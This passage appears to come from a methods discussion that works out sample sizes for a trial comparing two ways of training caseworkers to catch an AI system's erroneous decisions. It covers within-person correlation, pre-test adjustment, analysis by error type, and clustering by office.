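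The assumed correlation of 0.1 may also be too low. The spread of results in the tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between the same person's decisions on the ten wrong labels. Those labels were all wrong in the same way, so a person who trusted one probably trusted the rest. The correlation should be lower for caseworkers who face more varied errors, but nobody knows by how much.

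If the correlation is 0.6, adding enough cases to double the number of errors each caseworker sees would double the length of the test but reduce the number of caseworkers needed to compare overall catch rates only from 390 to 378 per group. Raising the AI's error rate would provide more errors without a longer test, but it would make general scepticism look more useful than it is at work.

The test before the training is a better remedy, because researchers can use it to adjust for existing differences between caseworkers. If results before and after the training had a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment would roughly halve the numbers in the table, and it would reduce them further if each person's results were more consistent.

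It also helps to analyse errors that fit the taught pattern separately from those that don't. Failure-specific training should raise the catch rate for errors that fit the pattern, while general scepticism should do better on the rest, so the two effects partly cancel out in the overall catch rate. Each effect is larger than the overall difference, and about 112 caseworkers per group would be enough to detect both separately, even at a correlation of 0.6. A trial of that size could show whether caseworkers learned the pattern and what happened to the other errors, but it might still be too small to show which training leads to fewer wrong overrides.

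Caseworkers who share an office may also tell each other what they have learned. Researchers could prevent this by assigning whole offices to the same training, but colleagues tend to have similar habits, so the trial would need about 45% more people if each office had ten caseworkers and the correlation between colleagues' results were 0.05. A pilot study with a few dozen caseworkers could provide a first estimate of how consistent individuals are before researchers recruit hundreds.
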